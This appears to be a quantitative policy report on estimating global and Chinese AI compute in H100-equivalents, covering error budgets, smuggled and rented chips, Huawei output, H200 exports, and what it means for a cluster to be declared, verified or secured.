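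The chart's poor coverage matters less for the proposal's main argument, which depends on how far other countries are behind the United States. If coverage were equally poor everywhere, their relative positions would still be right. But the absolute numbers would mislead anyone deciding how much to build. The proposal mentions European plans for "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. If these were GB300s, one gigafactory would add about 250,000 H100e and appear to quadruple the compute of the G7 countries outside the United States. If the chart captured only a tenth of those countries' compute, they already had about 790,000 H100e, and the same gigafactory would increase their total by about a third.

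## How uncertain the world total is

A total that counts only delivered chips, each once, can still be wrong by millions of H100e. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 but gives no interval for that figure, and we found no published interval for the world total elsewhere. Epoch AI does give 90% intervals for most chip models in each quarter, which we can use to roughly estimate the total's error.

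### What a 90% interval covers

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals, which are ranges it believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most extend about 1.5-fold above and below the central estimate, though those for Nvidia are narrower. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the price of each chip, the mix of chip models sold, and the share of a company's revenue that comes from AI chips.

The width of these ranges depends as much on judgement as on data. For the GB200, Epoch AI had a bank's estimate of $36,000 per chip for a complete rack and SemiAnalysis' estimate of $44,000 to $49,000. After allowing for networking and other parts, it arrived at $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". In its sales table, Epoch AI cautions against taking the Huawei intervals too literally. It also acknowledges some guesswork in *AI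 Chip Users* (2026), which reports the same kind of interval for AI developers.

A simulation captures uncertainty only in the inputs it varies. Its range doesn't account for a maker missing from the data or a mistaken assumption shared by every run. Amazon's Trainium2 is the clearest example. In January 2026, You and colleagues considered 2 to 3 million chips plausible, and a note in the data expressed relative confidence that the number was above 2 million. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate was too high because it put too many chips at Amazon's two main campuses (1.3 million) and assumed that these were only about half of the total, when the actual share was larger.

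Nvidia's disclosures provide another test of Epoch AI's intervals, which don't match them especially well. The upper ends of the intervals for every Blackwell model and quarter through October 2025 add up to 2.97 million chips, just short of the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive announced. The true count was therefore probably at or above the top of the model's range, even though Nvidia is the best-documented maker.

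The model comes closer to Nvidia's figure for the older Hopper chips, partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model using that figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. Fixing it raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly and ended up with almost the same total as before. This was a sensible use of the disclosure, but it means Nvidia's figure can no longer be used to test the model.

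The intervals also leave out uncertainty about whether the unit is suitable. Even an exact world total in 8-bit H100e can be a poor guide to how many AI agents the chips could run.

### Adding up the makers' errors

The error of a total depends on whether the errors of its parts tend to cancel. Suppose that five makers have 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the world's compute, and that each estimate has an error of 20%. If the errors are independent, one maker's overcount often offsets another's undercount, and the combined error is the square root of the summed squares:

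20% × √(0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 12.9%

If all five estimates are too high or too low together, nothing cancels and the total is also off by 20%. For cases in between, statisticians use a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The five squared shares add up to 0.415, so:

error of the total = 20% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.415)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 17%.

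If the makers' errors are independent, the largest maker accounts for most of the error in the world total. Its 20% error on 60% of the total contributes 12 percentage points by itself, and including the other four makers raises the total's error only to 12.9%. Halving the largest maker's error would cut the total's error to 7.6%, while halving the errors of all four others would cut it only to 12.2%. More research on small makers would therefore do little to improve the world total, though it may matter a lot for a particular country.

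The table applies this to Epoch AI's published intervals. For Nvidia, Google and AMD, it adds the lower ends for every model and quarter, and separately the upper ends. For Huawei, it adds the published intervals for 2024 (130,000 to 240,000 H100e) and 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). Epoch AI publishes no interval for Amazon, so that row combines Epoch AI's suggested 10% error bars on Trainium2 with its range of 200,000 to 1 million older Amazon chips. The totals cover chips sold up to autumn 2025, or up to December for Amazon and Huawei.

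| Maker | Central estimate (million H100e) | Range | Difference from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 9.6–13.4 | −15% to +18% |
| Google | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 | −29% to +33% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 0.9–1.2 | about −20% to +10% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | −28% to +36% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | −18% to +21% |
| All five, errors together | 17.3 | 14.0–21.0 | −19% to +21% |
| All five, makers independent | 17.3 | 15.3–19.6 | −12% to +14% |

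Applying the last two rows to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives ranges of about 16 to 24 million and 18 to 23 million.

Even the narrower range assumes that a maker's errors persist from quarter to quarter. If the errors in all 46 Nvidia rows were independent, Nvidia's total would be uncertain by only about 4%. Independence is implausible, because a mistake about the price of a GB200 affects every quarter in which Nvidia sold it.

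Some errors do cancel. Nvidia's revenue is known, so any dollar the model wrongly assigns to the B300 is missing from another product. Moving $1 billion from the B200 to the B300 changes the total by only about 9,000 H100e, because the two chips provide similar compute per dollar.

Other errors push the estimates for several chipmakers in the same direction. Epoch AI uses memory prices to estimate both what a TPU costs to make and how much more a GB300 costs than a GB200. If memory cost more than assumed, the TPU and the GB300 probably did too, and Epoch AI has overcounted both. It also relies on SemiAnalysis for evidence on Nvidia's prices, Huawei's chip mix and the timing of Amazon's production. It is reasonable to assume that the errors for different makers are partly correlated, which puts the total's error in the high teens.

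The price of Google's TPU v7 may soon matter more than any other. One research firm estimates it at $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's $12,000. The gap mattered little in 2025, when few v7s had shipped. But if the estimate of 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 assumes a price near $12,000 and consists mostly of v7s, using the lower price would raise it to nearly 3 million.

### Delay, failure and retirement

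Because the stock grows so fast, a short delay between sale and operation leaves a large part of it idle. If chips sold to date grow by a factor of g each year and take d years to start running, then:

running stock = sold stock × g^(−d)

Epoch AI found that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The table applies that rate to the roughly 31 million H100e that makers had sold by the end of June 2026.

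| Delay | Share of sold stock running | Running at mid-2026 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 90% | 28 |
| One quarter | 79% | 24 |
| Two quarters | 62% | 19 |

There is little evidence on actual delays. The only operator to report one directly is CoreWeave, which specialises in installing GPUs quickly. Its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025. Epoch AI assumed that about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, which corresponds to a delay of between four and five months at 2.6-fold annual growth. Amazon had planned to have a million Trainium2s at its Indiana campus by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it had about 714,000 in late December. This shortfall doesn't directly measure a delay, but it suggests that chips can arrive or start up well behind a company's schedule.

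A constant delay lowers the amount of running compute but doesn't change its growth rate. If the delay lengthened, perhaps because sites were waiting for power, growth would slow too. For example, if the delay rose from one quarter to two over a year while cumulative sales still grew 2.6-fold, running compute would grow only about 2.0-fold.

Retiring old chips has a much smaller effect. At 2.6-fold annual growth, scrapping every chip three years after its sale would remove 1 ÷ 2.6³, or about 6%, of the total. Scrapping them at two years would remove 15%, and at four years only 2%.

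The real figures are lower, because sales grew faster than this in 2023. Epoch AI's table lists just under 0.3 million H100e for 2022, which is 1.4% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Chips sold by mid-2023 come to 0.64 million H100e, or 2% of the mid-2026 total.

Epoch AI estimates a typical chip's life at 3 to 6 years but says the exact figures are disputed. Owners short of electricity have a reason to replace old chips early, since a GB300 does more than twice as much work per watt as an A100 at peak speed. But Epoch AI also reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which makes it expensive to switch off a working chip.

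Permanent failures could matter more than retirement, because they also affect new chips. No measured failure rate for a large fleet has turned up, so the following rates are invented. If a fraction f of working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them:

share lost = f ÷ (f + ln g)

With g = 2.6, the loss is 5% of the stock if f = 5% and 9% if f = 10%. The loss is close to the annual failure rate because the average chip is only about a year old. Replacements complicate the count further. A free warranty replacement restores the working stock without adding to revenue, while a chip bought to replace a broken one adds to sales but not to the number of chips in operation.

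### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI bases its 10% ceiling for missing makers on limited research into individual companies, estimates of memory and packaging supply, and the argument that any maker as large as AMD would have attracted more attention. The evidence on particular makers is incomplete, but it suggests a figure well below 10%. The percentages below are shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

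| Left out | Evidence | Possible size (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold before 2022 | Sales in 2022 were just under 0.3 million H100e | 0.3 million | 1.4% |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Target of 200,000–250,000 chips in 2025, probably missed | up to 0.25 million | 1.2% |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Forecast of 180,000 chips in 2025 | 0.2 million | 1% |
| Meta's own chips | "Hundreds of thousands", mostly old models | 0.1 million | 0.5% |
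| Groq | Expected revenue of $500 million in 2025 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Moore Threads | Expected revenue of 1.52 billion yuan in 2025 | 7,000 | under 0.1% |
| Microsoft Maia, Cerebras, SambaNova | No usable sales figures | unknown | unknown |

Several of these sizes rest on simple assumptions. The first row is based on the assumption that sales doubled every year before 2022, so sales in all earlier years together equal those in 2022. A Gaudi 3 is worth about one H100e by its specifications, but Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025, so it probably sold far fewer than planned. The Trainium3 row is based on an assumed speed of twice a Trainium2's, and the Meta row on an assumed 500,000 chips, each worth a fifth of an H100. The Groq row converts revenue to H100e at $25,000 each, the price of an H100.

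*Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (Semicon Leaders Asia, 2026) gives the revenue figure for Moore Threads, a Chinese chipmaker. If its chips matched the average price and speed of Cambricon's chip, that revenue would represent about 26,000 chips. Even if Moore Threads' chips were five times as good, they would hardly affect the world total.

The items with numbers add up to about 0.9 million H100e, or 4% to 5% of the world total. Microsoft is the largest company in the unknown row, though Epoch AI says Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

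Epoch AI treats sales of Nvidia's cheaper L40 data-centre GPU as zero, so its model converts the money buyers spent on L40s into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At the H100's price, that spending would appear in the data as 80,000 to 120,000 H100s that don't exist, though leaving out the L40s' own compute would offset some or all of the overcount. Smuggled Nvidia chips are already in the world total because somebody bought them from Nvidia first.

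Gaming cards could be the largest omission by peak performance. Epoch AI considers them minor because data centres bring in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue, but revenue understates the cards' peak performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 and peaks at about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.33 H100e. A billion dollars' worth of these cards has about 200,000 H100e, five times as much as a billion dollars' worth of H100s.

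Nvidia's products outside data centres earned roughly $15 billion in the nine months to October 2025. If $10 billion of this came from gaming cards with a similar ratio of speed to price, they added about 2 million H100e. But most of these cards run games in people's homes. An RTX 4090 is also badly suited to training large models, because it has only 24 GB of memory and no fast links to other cards. It is therefore reasonable to leave gaming cards out of a count of AI chips, but some do AI work, and nobody seems to know how many.

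### Testing the total against other evidence

Comparing two estimates tests only the inputs they don't share. Suppose two methods use the same chip prices, which contribute a 15% error, and each has a further independent error of 10%. Each method alone has an error of 18%, and averaging them reduces it only to 17% because the price error remains. The two results could match exactly and both be 15% too high.

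Capital spending is a good check on revenue because it comes from the buyers' accounts rather than the sellers'. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Makers sold about 11 million H100e in the first half of that year, which would have cost roughly $190 billion at the B300's price, or $370 billion a year. That leaves more than $600 billion a year for servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. If makers had sold twice as much compute at that price, chips alone would have taken three quarters of the spending, which seems too much. This check can therefore rule out a twofold undercount of recent sales, but not an error of 20%.

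Growth in spending also fits Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7-fold growth in the compute added, if we account for the switch to new chips. The hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI says chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these imply only 2.2-fold growth. To reach 2.7-fold, compute per dollar had to rise by about 60% in one year. The switch to Blackwell chips could explain that rise, since at Epoch AI's prices they provide 50% to 70% more compute per dollar than H100s. But this explanation uses the same prices as the sales estimate, so it can't reveal an error in them.

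Electricity use could in principle provide a more independent test. When Epoch AI first published its total of 15 million H100e, it calculated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Whole data centres draw roughly twice as much as their chips, which suggests more than 20 gigawatts if every chip were running at full power. In July 2026, Epoch AI put the actual draw of AI compute at "tens of gigawatts", which is consistent with that figure but would also be consistent with half or twice as many chips. That estimate may not be independent either, since the simplest way to estimate AI's power use is to start from the number of chips. A real test would need meter readings that separate AI servers from everything else in a data centre.

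Memory output sets only a loose limit on the world total. Epoch AI reports in its *FAQ* on chip components that its annual estimates agree with figures from JP Morgan, TrendForce and several other analysts. But these estimates take their chip volumes from the sales data, so any error in that data carries over. Memory that the model can't assign to known chips goes into a category called "Other", which reached about 38% of high-bandwidth memory supply in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies stockpiled memory before new US export controls. That is plausible, but with so much memory unassigned, the estimates could have missed a moderate number of chips in that quarter.

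Disclosures by chipmakers are the most informative tests because they give actual chip counts. They have also exposed the worst errors. In January 2026 Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2 was about 0.7 million H100e too high, while its estimate for Nvidia was up to 0.9 million too low. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the world total was more accurate than either estimate. Independent errors should tend to offset each other in this way, but two cases are too few to count on it.

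### An error budget

The compute actually running at the end of 2025 was probably about 15 million H100e, with a range of roughly 11 to 19 million. The central estimate starts with 20 million H100e sold, adds 5% for missing makers, and removes 5% for failed and retired chips. It then assumes that 73% of the remainder was running, the geometric midpoint between the cases of a six-week and a two-quarter delay. The range treats the four sources of error as independent and uses 17% for the error in the sales estimate. It is rough because several inputs are guesses, but it is probably more realistic than the intervals for sales alone.

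The table ranks the causes by the largest effect each could plausibly have on the figure of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The first cause applies only when the total is meant to describe running compute.

| Cause | Possible effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between sale and operation | −10% to −40% | Delays of six weeks to two quarters |
| Prices, product mix and revenue split | ±13% to ±20% | Published intervals, with independent or shared errors |
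| Missing makers | 0 to +10% | Epoch AI's judgement; known cases suggest less than 5% |
| Permanent failures | 0 to −9% | Invented rates of up to 10% a year |
| Retirement | −1% to −6% | All chips scrapped after three years |
| Mistaken assumptions | about ±5% each | Size of past corrections for Trainium2 and TPUs |
| Chips sold before 2022 | about +1% | Sales in 2022 |

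## China, smuggled chips and other compute that is hard to count

China's AI compute is harder to estimate than that of any other large country. Its companies import some chips legally, buy others from domestic makers, receive an unknown number in breach of US export controls, and rent more in data centres abroad. Central estimates of China's compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, mainly because analysts count different sources of compute.

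### Two routes to 2.8 million H100e

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of newsletter articles from April 2026, estimates the total in two ways. Aqib Zakaria counted the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained, and Nick Corvino estimated how many they would need for the work they do. They compared results only at the end, and both had reached about 2.8 million H100e.

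Zakaria's supply-side count has four parts:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Largest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.5 million H20s, 116,000 H800s |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | H100s, H200s and B200s |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei (701,000), nine smaller makers |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Clusters in Southeast Asia |
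| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The legally imported H20s come to only 224,000 H100e, but they would equal 1.8 million H100s if the unit were based on memory bandwidth.

The published interval is probably too wide for its inputs. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million H100e and the four high ends to 4.8 million, but adding the ends this way assumes that the four estimates are either all too low or all too high. If their errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. It could be narrower still, since a company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to buy smuggled ones.

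ChinaTalk's demand-side article works from workloads to chips:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
2. Chips assigned to inference are busy 55% of the time, so this takes 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
3. Training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so this takes another 128,000 H100e.
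4. Together these make 559,000 H100e, the fewest that could do the work.
5. Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, so the whole fleet is 559,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step:

| Share of fleet in use | Implied total (H100e) | Effect of lowering the share by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | +621,000 |
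| 20% | 2.8 million | +147,000 |
| 30% | 1.9 million | +64,000 |

He writes that one percentage point changes the result by roughly 186,000 H100e. That is the average over the whole range, (5.6 − 1.9) million ÷ 20. It doesn't hold at his central estimate, and it understates how fast the total rises when the share is low.

Step 5 has a bigger problem, because it seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips "doing anything at a given moment". By his own figures, 237,000 chips are running inference at a given moment and an average of 34,000 are running training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760). Dividing their sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. If the fleet were 2.8 million, 90% of China's AI compute would be idle on average, which is hard to reconcile with companies paying inflated prices for more.

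The workload figures are also uncertain. The largest inference item, 50,000 H100e for business customers, is based on OpenAI's disclosures and a guess that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk cites an official claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At the article's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e running continuously, 31 times the article's figure. China can't have that many, so either the official number includes a great many tokens that take little compute or the conversion rate is far too low.

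### How much the agreement proves

The two totals match mostly by luck. If inference utilisation can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, as Corvino allows, and fleet use from 10% to 30%, the demand-side method gives between 1.6 and 7.2 million H100e, so it would have been compatible with almost any supply-side result in that range.

The two articles also measure slightly different things, since the demand-side total estimates the chips China has purchased, while more than a third of the supply-side total is rented. Without rented chips, the supply-side count falls to 1.8 million. The demand-side method produces that number only if 31% of the fleet is in use, which is just outside Corvino's range. The comparison supports about as much confidence as ChinaTalk claims, which is only "within an order of magnitude".

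Epoch AI puts China's share at just over 5%, or a little more than 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Adding its later estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.8 million, the same as ChinaTalk's count without rented chips. The two totals are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for Huawei and legal Nvidia imports from Epoch AI, though their agreement looks better than the one at 2.8 million. They also differ in what they include, since Epoch AI counts more smuggled chips and ChinaTalk adds several small Chinese makers.

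An official Chinese figure could provide a more independent check. Another ChinaTalk reader cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. If these are 8-bit operations, that is 0.8 million H100e. If they are 16-bit operations, it is 1.6 million, close to the 1.8 million above. The reader's comment doesn't give the precision, and the government's figure may leave out smuggled chips or include hardware other than AI chips.

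### How analysts estimate smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the compute inside China would be smuggled.

One begins with indictments and press investigations, whose allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is worth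 about 111,000 H100e. Many of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations, then allows for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and reached China ÷ detection rate

The central estimate of the detection rate is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the range is 10% to 80%. A 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggled compute as an 80% rate, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth. The median estimate of smuggled compute is 530,000 H100e.

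The other calculation starts from the grey market inside China, where reporters have spoken to sellers and seen contracts:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking roughly the geometric mean of each range (75 sellers and 1,560 chips) and assuming that 82% of chips pass through sellers gives a total of about 143,000 chips. The low ends of the ranges give fewer than 10,000 chips, and the high ends give more than 2 million. Over both years, the median estimate from this method is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

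Combining the two calculations narrows the interval, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies, because both rely on the same journalism and probably include some of the same chips.

A single news story can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 had a median of 240,000 H100e, which rose to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 480,000, and about a third of the gap is because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Blackwells. An older Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, mentioned only "tens of thousands" of smuggled GPUs. The increase since then is due partly to more smuggling and partly to better information about it.

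Press reports often give the value of smuggled goods instead of the number of chips, which adds another source of error. At Nvidia's usual price of about $25,000 per chip, $1 billion buys 40,000 H200s. But by late October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At that price, $1 billion buys fewer than 9,000.

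Smuggling doesn't change the world total, but it makes other countries' totals too high. If the missing Megaspeed GPUs did go to China, anyone relying on import records would count 50,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia that are in China.

### Chips rented abroad

In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US research institute. The chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100e. They count as Japanese compute by location or owner, but as Chinese compute by user. Such deals were legal at the time. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

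An analyst who wants to know what Chinese developers can train needs the count by user. For China, the choice matters more than most of the errors in the chip counts:

| What counts as China's compute | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of the 20 million sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1.1 | just over 5% |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 | 9% |
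| All chips that Chinese companies can use, including those abroad | 2.8 | 14% |

The first two rows use Epoch AI's estimates, and the third adds ChinaTalk's 1.0 million for remote access. If Malaysia and Japan also counted the rented chips as their own, the world's national shares would add up to about 105%. A count strictly by owner would fall between the second and third rows, because Chinese companies own some of the clusters they use abroad.

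Europe 2031 puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts of power and about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips need more power for the same number of operations.

The rented amount is the least certain part of China's total. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.0 million H100e comes from a simulation that assigns a range to each known project and then applies a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked all four major US cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is all the compute available for rent after US AI labs have taken theirs, so it is the most China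 could rent. King thinks the actual amount is probably near 670,000, which would lower the 14% in the table to about 12%.

Any estimate of what Chinese developers can train should include the compute they rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This is unconvincing because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another, which they can do quickly if they are in the same building, wherever that is.

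In November 2026, the US government began counting compute by who uses it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That limit equals about 760 H100s, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be 45 times the limit.

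The rule may also produce better data. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US-headquartered companies that receive chips without a licence in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries must report monthly. These reports would go to the government, so public estimates might not improve.

### Huawei's output

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count. Estimates of its 2025 output already ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, and bases the number on where Huawei can get memory:

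| Chip | Number | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

In the last column, a 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.76. Only one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers expand and how much foreign memory Huawei can still get.

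Analysts who start from a different component get very different results. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis looked at factory capacity for the processors themselves and concluded that China could make several million Ascend dies a year with only part of that capacity. Those dies are of little use without memory, so the memory-based estimate is the better guide for now. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 range at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 160,000 to 400,000 H100e, which is less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

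Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e. For this comparison it measures both in TPP, which counts Nvidia's newest chips at their 4-bit speed. In the standard 8-bit unit, Huawei's total is about the same, but Nvidia's is lower. If all 5.9 million of Nvidia's chips were GB300s, they would come to 15 million H100e, and Huawei's output would be 6% of that. Nvidia's mix also includes faster Rubin chips, so the actual percentage would be lower.

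Huawei's chips may also deliver less of their peak speed than Nvidia's. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. If each 910C were counted as equal to an H20, the 650,000 in ChinaTalk's supply-side count would fall from 499,000 H100e to fewer than 100,000. That is an extreme case, since the 910C's peak speed is about five times the H20's, but China's total does depend heavily on datasheet figures that few outsiders have tested.

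### H200 exports and the total for 2026

Exports of Nvidia's H200 were the largest possible addition to China's compute in 2026. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January it began reviewing licence applications case by case. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the limit at 890,000 chips and calculated that this many would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million.

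Far fewer have arrived, because the Chinese government has held back approval for large imports. In November 2026, CNA reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third fiscal quarter and was no longer shipping any.

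These two reports are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia might have sold the rest in earlier quarters or recorded the sales under another country, or the stockpile might be smaller than the sources claim. If the stockpile is real, it belongs in a count of chips sold but not in a count of chips installed. Anyone counting chips by location would also have to decide whether to include Hong Kong in China's total.

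Chinese companies have also turned to weaker hardware. CNA says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. If each card scores below the 4,800 TPP threshold, 3 million of them are worth at most 0.9 million H100e. The figure is for orders rather than deliveries, and a dataset limited to data-centre chips could miss these cards entirely.

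By a rough count, mainland China would have chips worth about 3.3 million H100e in December 2026, before graphics cards and the smaller Chinese makers are included. It had 1.8 million a year earlier. Huawei adds 880,000 if Epoch AI is right, H200s add about 100,000 if Nvidia's third-quarter revenue covers most of them, and smuggling adds 480,000 if it continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025. The total would be 6% of the 51 million H100e that chipmakers are projected to have sold worldwide by then, down from 9% a year earlier. With IFP's range for Huawei, it would be between 2.5 and 2.8 million.

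Corvino's scenarios for the same date imply that China would need 5, 11 or 22 million H100e if its inference grows twofold, fivefold or tenfold during 2026. Chinese companies could reach only the first figure with this supply, and they would have to rent about 1.7 million H100e abroad to do so.

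## What makes a cluster declared, verified or secured

An inspector with access to the right warehouses in Hong Kong could settle within days whether they hold 600,000 H200s. The same visit would reveal nothing about what China's working chips are doing. Counting chips and checking their use are two of five conditions that writers often run together when they call a cluster "verified" or "secured":

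- Documented: outsiders know from public evidence that the cluster exists and roughly how large it is.
- Declared: the owner has reported its location and chips to an authority.
- Count checked: someone other than the owner has confirmed where the chips are and how many of each model there are.
- Use checked: someone other than the owner has confirmed what the chips are doing, or that they are switched off.
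- Protected: the operator meets a stated standard against theft, tampering or removal.

A site can meet some of these conditions and fail others because different people control the evidence. Only the owner can make a declaration, though anyone can buy a satellite image of the site. An inspector has to enter the building to count chips and usually needs access to the operator's software to check their use. The operator may pay for guards and locks without dealing with an authority.

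Consider an invented country with 1 million H100e in five clusters:

| Cluster | H100e | Documented | Declared | Count checked | Use checked | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company's campus | 400,000 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cloud company's rental site | 250,000 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Military site | 200,000 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| National research centre | 100,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
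| Start-up's first site | 50,000 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Share of all compute | | 80% | 75% | 35% | 10% | 20% |

The country could truthfully report a secured share anywhere from 10% to 80%, depending on what "secured" means. If it means protected, the share is 20%, all of it in a military site that no inspector has entered. If it means that inspectors have checked how the compute is used, the share is 10%, and none of that compute is protected. Readers can interpret a published share only if they know which definition it uses.

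### Public records and declarations

Documentation relies on permits, company statements and satellite images, which can reveal a site's size and power but rarely its chips. A declaration can fill that gap. A useful one would give the address, the owner and operator, the maximum power, and the number of chips of each model with their serial numbers. A declaration alone doesn't prove that these details are true, but inspectors can check them.

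One such test is to measure the site's electricity use. An H100 needs about 1,454 watts of IT power, so a site that declares 20,000 H100s should draw no more than about 29 megawatts for computing. If the meter shows 45 megawatts, the building must contain equipment that the owner left out. A reading of 15 megawatts is harder to interpret, because the chips could be idle or missing.

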